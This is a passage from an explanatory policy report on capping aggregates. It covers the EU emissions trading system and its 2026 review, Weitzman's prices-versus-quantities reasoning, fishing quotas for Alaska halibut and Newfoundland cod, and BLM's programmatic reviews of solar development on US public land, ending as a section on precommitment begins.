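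Colmer and colleagues tried to isolate the system's effect by matching French manufacturers that it covered with similar ones that it did not. They compared how each group's emissions changed after 2005, a method called difference-in-differences. A recession that hits both groups equally does not affect the comparison. Relative to the others, the covered firms cut their emissions by 14 percent in the first trading period and 16 percent in the second, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. They had mostly invested in cleaner production. The effect accounts for roughly 28 to 47 percent of the fall in industrial emissions over those years, so other causes probably produced more than half of it.

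Firms' strong response is a little surprising, since the price fell to zero during the period. One likely reason is that they were investing for later years. In 2006 and 2007, contracts for second-period allowances still traded at €15 to €20.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Colmer and colleagues cite studies that found reductions in Norway but none in Germany. For the United Kingdom, one study found no effect on firms' carbon emissions per unit of output, while another, of selected emitters in four countries, suggested that total emissions may have fallen. The evidence supports a moderate effect in some countries during the years of low prices. It is much less informative about the years since 2018, when allowances became far more expensive.

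If a government subsidizes solar power under a fixed cap, power stations need fewer allowances and sell the spare ones to other emitters. In the two-plant example, a subsidy that led the second plant to cut 20 tonnes would let the first cut 40 instead of 60, and total emissions would still be 140 tonnes. Economists call this the waterbed effect. The stability reserve weakens it by taking in some of the unused allowances, which are later cancelled.

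### Choosing between a cap and a tax

A government could instead tax each tonne emitted and let the total depend on how emitters respond. If it knew exactly what cuts would cost, it could reach the same total either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the American economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the government does not know the costs. If cuts cost more or less than expected, only the price changes under a cap, and only the total changes under a tax.

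Suppose the government plans a cut in emissions, but each tonne turns out to cost $20 more to cut than expected. Each further tonne costs $4 more to cut than the one before and prevents $1 less harm. The best response is to cut 4 tonnes less than planned. A cap holds plants to the original cut, and those 4 extra tonnes cost $40 more to cut than the harm they would have caused. Under a tax set to produce the planned cut, plants cut 5 tonnes less. That is 1 tonne too few, and the harm from that tonne exceeds the savings by $2.50.

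If the two slopes are swapped, each further tonne costs $1 more to cut than the last and prevents $4 less harm. The cap again wastes $40, but the tax wastes $640, because plants cut 20 tonnes less than planned when they should have cut only 4 tonnes less.

In general, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is *σ²*(*c* − *b*)/2*c*², where *c* is how fast the cost of cutting the next tonne rises, *b* is how fast the harm from the next tonne rises as emissions grow, and *σ²* is the variance of the cost surprise. A tax is better when *c* is greater than *b*, and a cap is better when *b* is greater. The size of the harm is not in the formula, so a tax may still be better for a very harmful pollutant.

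In the stove example, every stove did the same harm however many there were, so Weitzman's rule favours a charge. A fish stock close to collapse is a better case for a quantity limit, and regulators usually manage fisheries with such limits.

Carbon dioxide looks more like the stoves because it builds up over many decades, so one year's emissions barely change the harm done by the next tonne. This is why many economists prefer a carbon tax. The argument is weaker over several decades, when a tax set too low could add a lot to total emissions, or if the climate has thresholds beyond which damage rises sharply. Europe also had a political reason to choose trading. EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state, and a proposed carbon tax had failed in the 1990s, but governments could pass a trading system by majority vote.

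### Production that moves abroad

A cap on European emissions achieves little if a steelmaker closes a furnace in Germany and its customers import the same steel from a country with no carbon price. Climate economists call this carbon leakage. Colmer and colleagues found no sign of it among French manufacturers, whose imports neither grew nor became more carbon-intensive. But allowance prices were low for much of the study period, and manufacturers received most of their allowances free.

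Free allowances discourage firms from leaving, because a firm that closes its plant stops receiving them. They still cover about 75 percent of industrial emissions on average, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*. But governments give up the auction revenue, and the price of steel or cement may include little of the carbon cost.

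The EU intends to replace this protection with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It applies to goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertilizer, and importers became liable for it in January 2026. If making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and an allowance costs €75, the full charge would be €150, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. The charge increases as the EU gives the same industries fewer free allowances.

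The carbon charge on imports leaves some gaps. A European steelmaker selling in Brazil still competes with producers who pay nothing for carbon. A foreign producer can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which reduces the charge without cutting emissions. It is too early to know how much either gap will matter.

### The 2026 review

EU law requires regular reviews of the trading system, and in July 2026 the Commission proposed rules for 2031 to 2040 that would slow the fall in the cap to 3.7 percent of the baseline a year until 2035 and 1.7 percent after that. Over ten years the cap would fall by 27 percent of the baseline, compared with 44 percent at the rate planned for 2030. According to HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Commission's reason is that the present rate would take the cap to zero around 2040, faster than the EU needs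 to meet its target of cutting net emissions by 90 percent from 1990 levels.

The Commission also proposed to buy 260 million international credits from 2036. These would pay for cuts outside Europe and allow European emissions to exceed the cap. Xinhua reported in *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) that the stability reserve would hold back 12 percent of surplus allowances instead of 24, and that industries covered by the border charge would keep some free allowances until 2038. Under the current plan, those free allowances end in 2034.

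Ten governments, enough to block the law, wanted more and had written to the Commission, Makuch reported the day before the proposal in *10 EU countries demand up to extra decade of carbon pollution permits* (2026). A week later ministers met in Dublin and disagreed most sharply over the conditions attached to free allowances. The Commission wanted to release 80 percent of these allowances only to companies with a decarbonization plan, according to Makuch's *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (2026).

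In November a leaked compromise offered industry further concessions on free allowances and foreign credits, which environmental groups warned could undermine the 2040 target (Euronews, *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026). Eight governments then jointly defended the market against calls for delay (Euronews, *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026). The reform survived a key vote in early December but still faced a centre-right rebellion (Euronews, *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion*, 2026).

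Like Britain's carbon budgets, the EU's cap lasts only as long as later politicians leave it in place. There are good reasons to revise a cap, and the US sulphur programme suffered because the EPA could not change its cap. But a firm deciding today whether to build a cleaner furnace must guess what the cap will be in 2040, and each round of concessions gives it another reason to wait.

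## Capping the catch: fishing quotas

A government can set limits on carbon emissions years ahead, but a fish stock grows and shrinks with the weather, its food supply and the number of young fish that survive. Fisheries regulators therefore usually set a new cap, called the total allowable catch, every year or so. Many governments also divide the total into individual transferable quotas. Each quota gives its holder the right to catch a percentage of the total, and the holder can sell that right.

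### The race for halibut

Regulators long limited fishing indirectly, by licensing boats, restricting nets and hooks, or shortening the season. But each rule leaves fishers other ways to catch more. If a government limits the number of boats, owners build bigger ones, and if it shortens the season, they fish day and night.

The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), run jointly by the United States and Canada, already set a total catch of Pacific halibut, a large flatfish, for each area and closed the season when the fleet reached it. But the total belonged to the fleet as a whole, so a fisher could claim a halibut only by catching it before somebody else did. Pautzke and Oliver (1997), in *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program*, report that the season off Kodiak, Alaska, lasted about 150 days in 1970 and fewer than 100 days by the end of the decade. By 1990 it had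 shrunk to three or four openings of a day or two each, although the stock was in good shape.

Crews went out on those days whatever the weather. They set more line than they could retrieve, and in 1990 the lost gear killed almost 2 million pounds of halibut. Processors received much of the year's catch at once and froze most of it. The fleet sometimes exceeded the catch limit before anyone could close the fishery.

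The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which recommends rules for federal waters off Alaska, tried to keep new boats out for three years from 1983. The White House budget office objected that this would shut out people who could fish at a profit, and suggested individual quotas instead. The debate made the crowding worse, because anyone who expected a limit had a reason to start fishing at once and build up a record that might earn a permit. The number of owners fishing for halibut rose from 2,479 in 1985 to 3,883 in 1990.

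### How individual shares change the incentive

Suppose 100 identical boats share a quota of 1,000 tonnes, and fish sell for $2,000 a tonne. Each boat catches 10 tonnes. A bigger engine costs $8,000 a year and lets a boat catch fish twice as fast. The first owner to buy one catches almost 20 tonnes and earns nearly $20,000 more, before paying for the engine. The last owner without one would catch only about 5 tonnes, so has to buy one too. Each boat then catches 10 tonnes again, but the fleet spends $800,000 a year on engines that bring in no extra fish.

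If each owner instead has the right to catch 1 percent of the total, or 10 tonnes, a bigger engine does not increase anyone's catch. An owner will buy one only if it makes those 10 tonnes cheaper to catch or easier to sell.

Alaska's halibut fishery changed to individual quotas in 1995. Each quota is a percentage of the total catch, so a fisher with 0.1 percent may catch 40,000 pounds when the total is 40 million pounds, and 30,000 when it falls to 30 million. An emissions allowance, by contrast, always covers one tonne. New Zealand first set its quotas as fixed tonnages, in 1986, so the government had to buy quota back whenever it wanted to cut the catch. This proved too expensive, and the government switched to percentages in 1990.

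A percentage share also gives its holder a reason to support a lower total today, because a larger stock makes the share more valuable. But this incentive does little to stop cheating. A fisher with 0.1 percent of the quota who secretly lands an extra tonne keeps all the money and bears a thousandth of the loss to future catches. Alaska therefore made fishers radio before landing, and recorded each catch against the holder's quota.

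The race ended almost immediately. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) uses an index of the share of possible fishing days on which boats fished. This index rose from 0.01 in 1992–94 to between 0.68 and 0.75 under the quotas. The quota season initially ran from mid-March to mid-November, and in 2026 it ran from March 26 to December 7. Fishers could sell fresh halibut for most of the year, avoid bad weather and sleep more at sea.

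The halibut have done less well. Spawning stock estimates have fallen by nearly 80 percent over the long term, according to National Fisherman's *Sanctions threats loom as IPHC sets historic low 2026 halibut harvest*. IPHC's *Compendium of Published Meeting Documents* (2026) reports a 34 percent decline between 2016 and 2024, followed by an 8 percent recovery. Average fish size has also fallen, so fishing may not be the only cause. Dividing the total catch among fishers stops them from racing each other, but somebody still has to choose the right total. For 2026, Canada and the United States agreed on 29.33 million pounds, 1.3 percent less than the year before. Canada accepted a 7.2 percent cut and the United States none, according to IPHC (2026).

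### Comparing fisheries with and without quotas

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had individual quotas by 2003. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was less than 10 percent of its previous record. By 2003 about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed, but the rate among those with quotas was about half the rate among the others.

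Governments did not choose the quota fisheries at random. Many were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, and regulators may have preferred to introduce quotas where the fish were already doing well. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching quota fisheries with others that were in the same ecosystem or caught related fish, and comparing each fishery with its own past. In the matched comparisons, quota fisheries were about 7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed. Each further year under quotas lowered the risk by about half a percentage point, enough to cancel the upward trend in collapses elsewhere.

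A government that introduces quotas often hires more inspectors and sets a stricter total at the same time, and matching fisheries by place and type of fish could not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of dividing the total. The study's measure of collapse is also crude, because a catch can fall when a regulator closes a fishery to let it recover. Costello and colleagues calculated that only 9 percent of fisheries would have been in collapse by 2003 if all of them had adopted quotas in 1970. That estimate assumes quotas would work as well in countries with little money for science or enforcement, which seems optimistic.

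The evidence on the race to fish is stronger. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched each of 39 US fisheries that adopted quotas or similar rights with a fishery that did not, and compared the timing of their catches before and after the change. On average, the new rights spread the catch over a longer season. Some fisheries where boats caught several species were exceptions, since crews could catch the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones.

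Displacement could exaggerate the result. Many boats that left the halibut and sablefish fisheries moved into other fisheries. If some of those fisheries served as the comparison, the newcomers would have sped up the race to fish there and made the effect of quotas look larger. But the halibut season lengthened from days to months, a change much too large for displacement to explain.

### Newfoundland's northern cod

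Regulators have to base the total on an estimate of how many fish there are. Off Newfoundland, in eastern Canada, the estimate was badly wrong. Boats from more than a dozen countries caught about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod there in 1968. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, reduced foreign fishing and set totals meant to let the stock recover. During the 1980s it also divided the offshore catch among fishing companies, so part of the fleet had something close to individual quotas.

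Government scientists tracked the cod through commercial catch rates and survey tows by research ships. The commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet was becoming more efficient. The research ships found fewer fish. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991) reports that the assessments usually settled on a figure midway between the two, and that there was no justification for giving more weight to either.

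Then the 1986 survey found far more cod than earlier ones. The scientists already suspected that cold water had made the 1984 and 1985 survey results too low, so they found the jump easier to believe. Their 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. They later concluded that the true figure for 1986 was only about 60 percent of their original estimate.

By early 1989 they had recognized the mistake. Their usual rule now implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for that year, less than half the previous total. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which the new estimates suggested would keep the stock steady for a year. The stock did not recover, and in 1992 Canada closed the commercial fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work.

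Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, point out that optimistic science can lead to total quotas that are too high and encourage companies to build more boats than the stock can support. Very cold water also arrived around the same time, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural deaths peaked in 1992–94 at a rate that would kill more than 90 percent of the cod in a year, even without fishing. With a lower total quota, more cod would have survived those years, but the stock might still have collapsed.

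Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a total quota of 18,000 tonnes, and raised it to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. The 2026 assessment gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone", where the weight of spawning fish is more than 80 percent of the level that would support the largest sustainable catch.

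Scientists have lowered their estimate of that level, so the official status has improved faster than the number of cod. Even so, the assessment estimates that the spawning stock grew from 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000 in 2026, so Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* goes too far when it argues that there has been no meaningful increase in the fish themselves.

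Another conservation group, Oceans North (2026), had advised keeping the catch from all sources at 42,867 tonnes. The assessment gives a 36 percent chance that, at that level, the stock would be smaller in 2029 than in 2026. At 64,301 tonnes, roughly the new total plus a few thousand tonnes for recreational fishing, the chance is 44 percent. The extra risk is modest if the estimates are right. But nobody directly measures the recreational catch, and a month before raising the total, the government had extended recreational fishing to seven days a week.

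The increase also made it easier to change how the quota was divided. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) shows that the small inshore boats' share fell from 80 to 70 percent and the larger boats' share rose from 10 to 20 percent. Because the total had grown so much, the inshore fleet still received 10,900 tonnes more than in 2025.

### Who received the quotas

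Fishing quotas, like the permits in the stove example, are valuable enough to fight over, and most governments have given them free to people who were already fishing.

In Alaska, halibut quota went to people who had owned or leased boats that landed fish between 1988 and 1990. The amount depended on their best five years since 1984. The council reasoned that boat owners and leaseholders had risked their money. Crew members on those boats received nothing unless they also owned or leased a boat.

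Suppose a quota given out for free earns its holder $20,000 a year after all costs, including wages. At an interest rate of 10 percent, it is worth about $200,000. The first holder can sell it and retire. The buyer borrows $200,000, pays $20,000 a year in interest and is left with an ordinary wage, so most of the benefit of ending the race has gone to the first generation.

Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski (2019), in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota Program*, followed the two fisheries for 20 years. By 2014, the number of active halibut boats had fallen by 73 percent, and the two fisheries together had probably lost several thousand crew jobs. Crew members who stayed told the researchers they earned more, and more predictably, although their share of each boat's revenue had fallen. By 2015, newcomers who had bought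 quota held 56 percent of the halibut total, but fewer people were entering each year.

Some owners stopped fishing and hired skippers instead. These skippers landed 13 percent of the halibut in 1995 and 46 percent in 2010. The owners typically kept 50 to 60 percent of the revenue, and the skippers paid the crew and running costs out of the rest.

Small coastal villages also lost quota. Each sale suited the buyer and the seller, but enough sales could leave a village with almost no right to fish, which is the problem Kahn described. In 2004 the council let 42 communities buy quota collectively and lease it to residents, but they had to pay the market price for rights that their neighbours had received free.

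Iceland had a larger political fight over quotas, because fishing was important to its economy. It gave cod quotas to boat owners in 1984, based on their recent catches, and a 1990 law made quotas freely transferable. The law also declared the fish stocks the nation's common property, yet Icelanders were soon calling the largest holders "quota kings". Two fishermen who had to lease quota from others fished without it in protest, and a court convicted them. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them by letting the original recipients keep a public resource permanently. Iceland kept the quotas but opened a small summer fishery to boats without quota. It also charges quota holders a fee, which parliament raised in July 2025 after weeks of obstruction by the opposition.

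In New Zealand the government gave away fishing rights that Māori already claimed. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 had promised Māori undisturbed possession of their fisheries. In 1983 the government had removed part-time fishers, many of them Māori, from the industry, so they had no recent catches to earn them quota. Māori tribes went to court in 1987 and stopped the quota system from expanding to more species. Under a settlement in 1992, the government paid NZ$150 million to help Māori buy half of Sealord, a large fishing company, and promised them 20 percent of the quota for species added later. In return, Māori gave up further commercial fishing claims. Dividing the assets among the tribes took more than another decade of argument.

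### Limits on buying and selling

Defenders of transferable quotas usually argue that most of these fisheries had too many boats. If owners can sell their quotas, those who want to leave are paid to go, and the catch moves to whoever can land it most cheaply. A ban on sales would keep the surplus boats fishing.

To limit concentration, governments have capped how much quota one owner may hold. New Zealand allows a single owner 35 percent of the quota for most species and 45 percent for some deepwater fish, which require large ships. Iceland limits a company to 12 percent of the value of all quotas. Alaska's limit for halibut is 0.5 percent in most areas.

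Alaska also divides halibut quota by size of boat, to stop large boats from buying out small ones. Before the scheme began, analysts expected it to bring benefits of $30.1 million to $67.6 million a year across halibut and sablefish, and expected unrestricted quota trading between boat sizes to add another $11.0 million to $13.9 million. The council gave up the additional gain to protect small boats, with some success. Boats under 35 feet made up 38 percent of the halibut fleet before 1995 and have averaged 35 percent since.

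The rule against absentee owners worked less well. Most people who buy quota must be on board when their fish are caught, but the council exempted the original recipients. The exemption also covered any quota they bought later, so they could hire skippers to catch that too. Some buyers who are not exempt reportedly comply by riding along without fishing.

A study of Norwegian coastal boats suggests that a fishery can gain a good deal from ending the race to fish, even if owners cannot sell their quotas to whomever they like. Liu, Pincinato and colleagues (2024) compared two similar groups of boats under different management, one of which had individual quotas that owners could transfer only to a limited extent. The quotas raised productivity, and also prices for some of the main species. The study did not compare these quotas with more freely tradable ones.

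## Reviewing a whole programme at once: solar power on US public land

Regulators can add up a fishing catch in tonnes, but the harm from solar plants in a desert is harder to add up because it depends on which valleys companies build in. A programmatic review can at least consider all the likely plants together. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages about 245 million acres of US public land, used such reviews in 2012 and 2024 to decide where companies could apply to build large solar plants. Both times it estimated how much land the industry would need but did not cap the amount.

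### How later reviews build on the first

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must publish an environmental impact statement before taking any major action that could significantly affect the environment. Approving a large solar plant on public land usually counts as such an action. Suppose companies propose 30 plants, and each would destroy 1 percent of a region's habitat for the desert tortoise, a threatened species. If the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) reviews the plants separately, its staff can truthfully call each loss small. If they prepare a programmatic statement covering all 30, they have to report a loss of 30 percent.

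BLM can then rely on the programmatic statement when it reviews each plant, a practice called tiering. Its staff refer to the statement for general effects, such as how fences and access roads affect tortoises, and study only what is specific to the site, like a burial ground or a dry stream bed.

Tiering saves money only if enough projects follow the programmatic review. Suppose a full review of one plant costs $3 million, while a programmatic review costs $20 million and cuts the cost of each later review to $1 million. The programmatic review pays for itself after ten plants. With 30 plants, the government and the companies spend $50 million instead of $90 million, but with only four they spend $24 million instead of $12 million.

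### The 2012 Western Solar Plan

The Bureau of Land Management's (BLM) first plan covered solar plants of more than 20 megawatts in six southwestern states. BLM's *Solar Energy Permitting and Program Resources* describes the plan's three categories of land. The acreages come from KCET's *Interior Approves Public Lands Solar Plan* and LPDD's *Western Solar Plan*.

| Category | Area | Treatment of large solar plants |
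|---|---|---|
| Solar energy zones | 285,000 acres in 17 zones | Companies bid for leases and get priority |
| Variance areas | About 19 million acres | BLM considers each application case by case |
| Exclusion areas | About 79 million acres | BLM accepts no applications |

BLM approved the first three projects under the plan in June 2015, all in the Dry Lake zone near Las Vegas. They totalled 440 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *First Projects Under Western Solar Plan Get DOI's OK*. The Wilderness Society's *Solar project permitting time cut in half when inside Solar Energy Zone* reports that their permits took an average of 9.7 months, compared with an earlier average of 20.4 months for solar projects on BLM land.

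That comparison probably makes the zones look better than they are. It rests on three projects in one place, and the earlier average includes the first large solar plants BLM approved, when its staff were still learning. The comparison also leaves out the years BLM spent preparing the plan. Still, a company that wants to build cares mostly about its own wait, and ten months is a large saving.

It is harder to say how many companies the zones attracted. A count of the projects inside them could mislead, because the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) drew some zones around projects that companies had already proposed. The largest zone, Riverside East in California, made up about half of all the zoned land. BLM's *Approved Authorizations and First-in-Line Pending Applications within Proposed Solar Energy Zones* (2012) lists nine approved or pending projects there five months before the plan took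 effect. They covered almost 57,000 acres, or 38 percent of the zone. Two zones in Arizona had no projects.

Elsewhere, the zones missed places that developers wanted. The Four Corners area of New Mexico, where coal plants were closing and freeing up power lines, had none. Companies there had to use what a report by the energy research group IEEFA called a "lengthy and maze-like variance process", quoted in pv magazine's *The Bureau of Land Management has ignored most possibilities for solar development* (2020). The outcome could depend on the attitude and competence of the local BLM office.

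BLM had promised to assess the need for new or larger zones at least once every five years. It did not do so, according to a letter from 14 conservation and community groups, the Montana Environmental Information Center's *Comments on the Draft Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement for Utility-Scale Solar Energy* (2024). The groups considered this a main reason why the zones never reached their potential. They also blamed BLM's delay in issuing leasing rules until 2016 and the first Trump administration's failure to offer leases. When a programmatic review goes out of date, it is often because the agency's staff move on after finishing the study and nobody outside can easily make them update it.

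### The 2024 update

By 2024 BLM had mostly given up on zones. Its updated plan kept nearly all the existing ones but created no more. It also abolished the variance areas, added Idaho, Montana, Oregon, Washington and Wyoming, and covered plants as small as 5 megawatts. The California desert has a separate plan.

Companies may now apply to build within 15 miles of an existing or planned power line, or on land that people or invasive weeds have damaged. Steep slopes, critical habitat for endangered species, the main migration routes of big game and many other places are off limits. The Bureau of Land Management's *Final Utility-Scale Solar Energy Programmatic EIS* (2024) estimates that these rules leave 31.7 million acres open and exclude 130.3 million.

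The Bureau of Land Management expects solar plants to use at most 700,000 of the open acres, about 2 percent, over 20 years. Its *Record of Decision for Utility-Scale Solar Energy Development* (2024) defends this wide margin as leaving room for local objections and other uses of the land. It adds that open land is not necessarily suitable for a solar plant, and that every project still needs its own review.

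The conservation groups preferred a smaller option that would have opened only land that was both damaged and near a power line. That would have left roughly 9 million acres open, still about 12 times what BLM expected the industry to use. They argued that companies applying across a much larger area would run into the same unforeseen conflicts and delays as in the old variance areas.

The groups have a good point, and the impact statement supports it. BLM compared several maps but assumed that companies would build the same amount under each one. It concluded that the effects on wildlife, rare species and soils would depend on the specific locations and would probably be similar under all the new maps. The review was therefore too general to settle much about the open land. It also offered no option to build less in total.

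The 700,000 acres are a forecast, so BLM does not have to pause when the industry reaches that figure. The plan also does not limit how much companies may build in one state or county. Nevada has 11.8 million of the open acres, more than a third of the total. Esmeralda 7, a group of seven proposed plants near Tonopah, Nevada, covered about 118,000 acres, or 17 percent of what BLM expected in all 11 states over two decades. Even if solar building does little harm across the West as a whole, it could transform a single valley where plants are concentrated.

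The exclusions have more effect because BLM wrote them into its local land-use plans, which its officials have to follow until somebody amends them. An impact statement alone binds nobody, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to study the harm but lets it go ahead anyway. The solar plan is much better at keeping solar plants out of certain places than at controlling how many companies build in the rest.

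### Solar permits in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration soon showed that permits can become harder to get even where land is open to solar development. In July 2025 the Interior Department, which oversees BLM, began requiring the secretary or deputy secretary to sign off on every step of a wind or solar permit. In August it told staff to consider a project's "capacity density", according to the department's *Secretary Burgum Announces Order to Rein In Environmentally Damaging Wind and Solar* (2025). Capacity density is roughly how much power a plant can produce per acre, a measure that favours gas, coal and nuclear plants.

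Neither step changed the map, but solar permitting largely stopped. *Interior bends on solar, but wind energy on public lands remains stalled* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that BLM resumed work on about 20 solar projects in January 2026. A Wilderness Society official told Stevenson in March that BLM had received no new wind or solar applications since the restrictions began. In July, BLM started an environmental analysis of another Nevada solar farm and said it could decide by June 2028, according to *BLM advances solar project despite Trump's permitting squeeze* (Stevenson, 2026). That would take nearly two years, about as long as permits took before the zones existed.

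BLM also abandoned the joint review of Esmeralda 7. Under the Biden administration it had published a draft programmatic statement for all seven plants, and a separate analysis of each was to build on it. In October 2025 a spokesperson told Utility Dive that the companies could submit individual proposals instead, "to more effectively analyze potential impacts". Seven plants side by side in one valley are about as strong a case for a joint review as one could find, although separate reviews may well describe each site better. BLM's staff can now approve the plants one at a time.

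Permitting had resumed by November 2026. On November 20, BLM approved a solar project on tortoise habitat with almost no public notice, according to a press release from the project's opponents (Kuhn, 2026, *Trump Administration Permits Solar Energy Project on Crucial Desert Tortoise Habitat*). The same month, the agency proposed shortening its land-use planning process, which its director called too slow and too complicated (Klingsporn, 2026, *Trump administration wants to trim BLM process behind Rock Springs Resource Management*).

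Congress has made the plans less secure. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets it cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority and bars the agency from issuing a similar one. In 2025 Congress used the act against land-use plans for the first time, including plans for parts of Alaska, Montana and North Dakota. New rules can't take effect until agencies send them to Congress, but agencies had seldom sent land-use plans because they did not regard the plans as rules. Van Tuyn (2026) argues in *Congress Tosses a Wrench in the Gears of Public Land Management* that this casts doubt on the validity of every plan since 1996. If courts agree, opponents of any project could challenge the plan it depends on.

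An earlier study can replace a later one only where the two projects raise the same questions. BLM approved the first data centre on federal land, in Nevada, by relying on a review it had completed for a solar plant. In September 2026 an Interior Department appeals board put the approval on hold, finding that environmental groups were likely to show that relying on the solar review broke the law, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. The solar review covered a single plant, so this was not tiering in the usual sense, but tiering has the same limit.

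### Seven County and the withdrawn rules

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal rail regulator for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that the regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects. It also held that courts should accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a review if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

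The ruling probably makes programmatic reviews easier to defend, since judges will be less likely to reject one for being too general. It also makes them more important, because if the review of one project can ignore other projects, the programmatic review may be the only place where anyone considers their combined effects.

But an agency can often avoid doing one. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), campaigners wanted the Interior Department to review coal mining across the northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court said the department did not have to, because it had not proposed a plan for the region. The Court added, though, that an agency must consider pending proposals together if their effects will combine in one region. It is unclear how much of that duty survives the deference to agencies required by *Seven County*, and Esmeralda 7 could test it.

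The White House Council on Environmental Quality had meanwhile withdrawn its review rules for all federal agencies, effective April 2025. That July, the Interior Department moved most of its own procedures into a non-binding handbook. The council's original 1978 rules had required agencies to count effects that were "individually minor but collectively significant", which is very close to the problem Kahn described. The law still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it does not specify that small effects add up.

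Agencies can still use tiering because Congress wrote it into law in 2023. An agency may rely on a programmatic review for five years without checking it again, unless important new information appears. After five years, it must re-examine the analysis and its assumptions before using the review. If this rule had existed earlier, BLM would have had to re-examine its 2012 review from 2017 onwards. The same law limits an impact statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex subject, not counting appendices. That is little space to cover 11 states, so future programmatic reviews may be even more general.

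### Strategic environmental assessment in Europe

The EU's equivalent is strategic environmental assessment, which a 2001 directive made compulsory from 2004. It applies to public plans in fields such as energy, transport, waste and land use if they set the framework for later permits. The authority must describe the plan's likely effects, compare reasonable alternatives, consult the public and later monitor the actual effects. It must take the findings into account but, as in the United States, may still choose a more harmful option.

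European courts have read the duty broadly. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Flanders, in Belgium, should have assessed its general rules on noise and flickering shadows from wind turbines, even though the rules named no site. An American agency would have had more freedom to leave such questions to the review of each permit.

The European Commission has evaluated the directive several times. In 2009 it reported that authorities often struggled to find good data and reasonable alternatives, and that few countries had developed methods for monitoring. Its fuller evaluation in 2019 was favourable overall, finding that the assessments had brought environmental concerns into planning at a reasonable cost. But their influence depended heavily on timing, and an assessment begun when the plan was nearly finished was more of a formality. The evaluation could not put a reliable figure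 on the benefits, which is unsurprising, since nobody knows what the authorities would have planned without the assessments.

In 2023 the EU gave these assessments much more weight for renewable energy. Member states had until February 2026 to designate "acceleration areas" for wind, solar or other renewable projects, after a strategic assessment of the plan. A project inside an area normally needs no full environmental assessment of its own if it follows the plan's rules for limiting harm. Officials screen it for serious effects that the planners did not foresee, usually within 45 days, and should decide on most onshore permits within a year. BLM's zones never offered companies that much. But if the planners overlook a rare bird or a wetland, this screening may be the last chance to notice it.

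## Binding future decisions and forcing reviews: carbon budgets, sunset clauses and AI company pledges

The Bureau of Land Management promised to reassess its solar zones every five years but did not do so. A decision about an aggregate achieves little if later officials can ignore it, so some legislatures try to bind those officials.

In the UK, a limit on national emissions stays in force unless a later Parliament votes to change it. A sunset clause instead ends a law or an agency unless later legislators vote to keep it. AI companies have made promises about their conduct, but a company can usually rewrite its own promise.

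### Ulysses and the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

Elster's definition requires the binding to work through something outside people's own heads, such as a rope rather than a private resolution to ignore the Sirens. Binding must also be easier than resisting later would have been.

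Elster at first applied the idea to constitutions, as a way for a society to protect itself from its own bad impulses. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) largely took this back. The historian Jens Arup Seip had persuaded him by saying, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. A majority that passes a law restrains the minority and the next government, neither of which asked to be bound.

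Another question is who should be able to loosen a limit. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to keep him tied or the one at the mast who asks to be freed. In the story the answer is easy because the song is deadly. A later parliament that wants to loosen a limit is harder to judge, because it may be giving in to short-term pressure or it may have learned something.

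### The UK's carbon budgets

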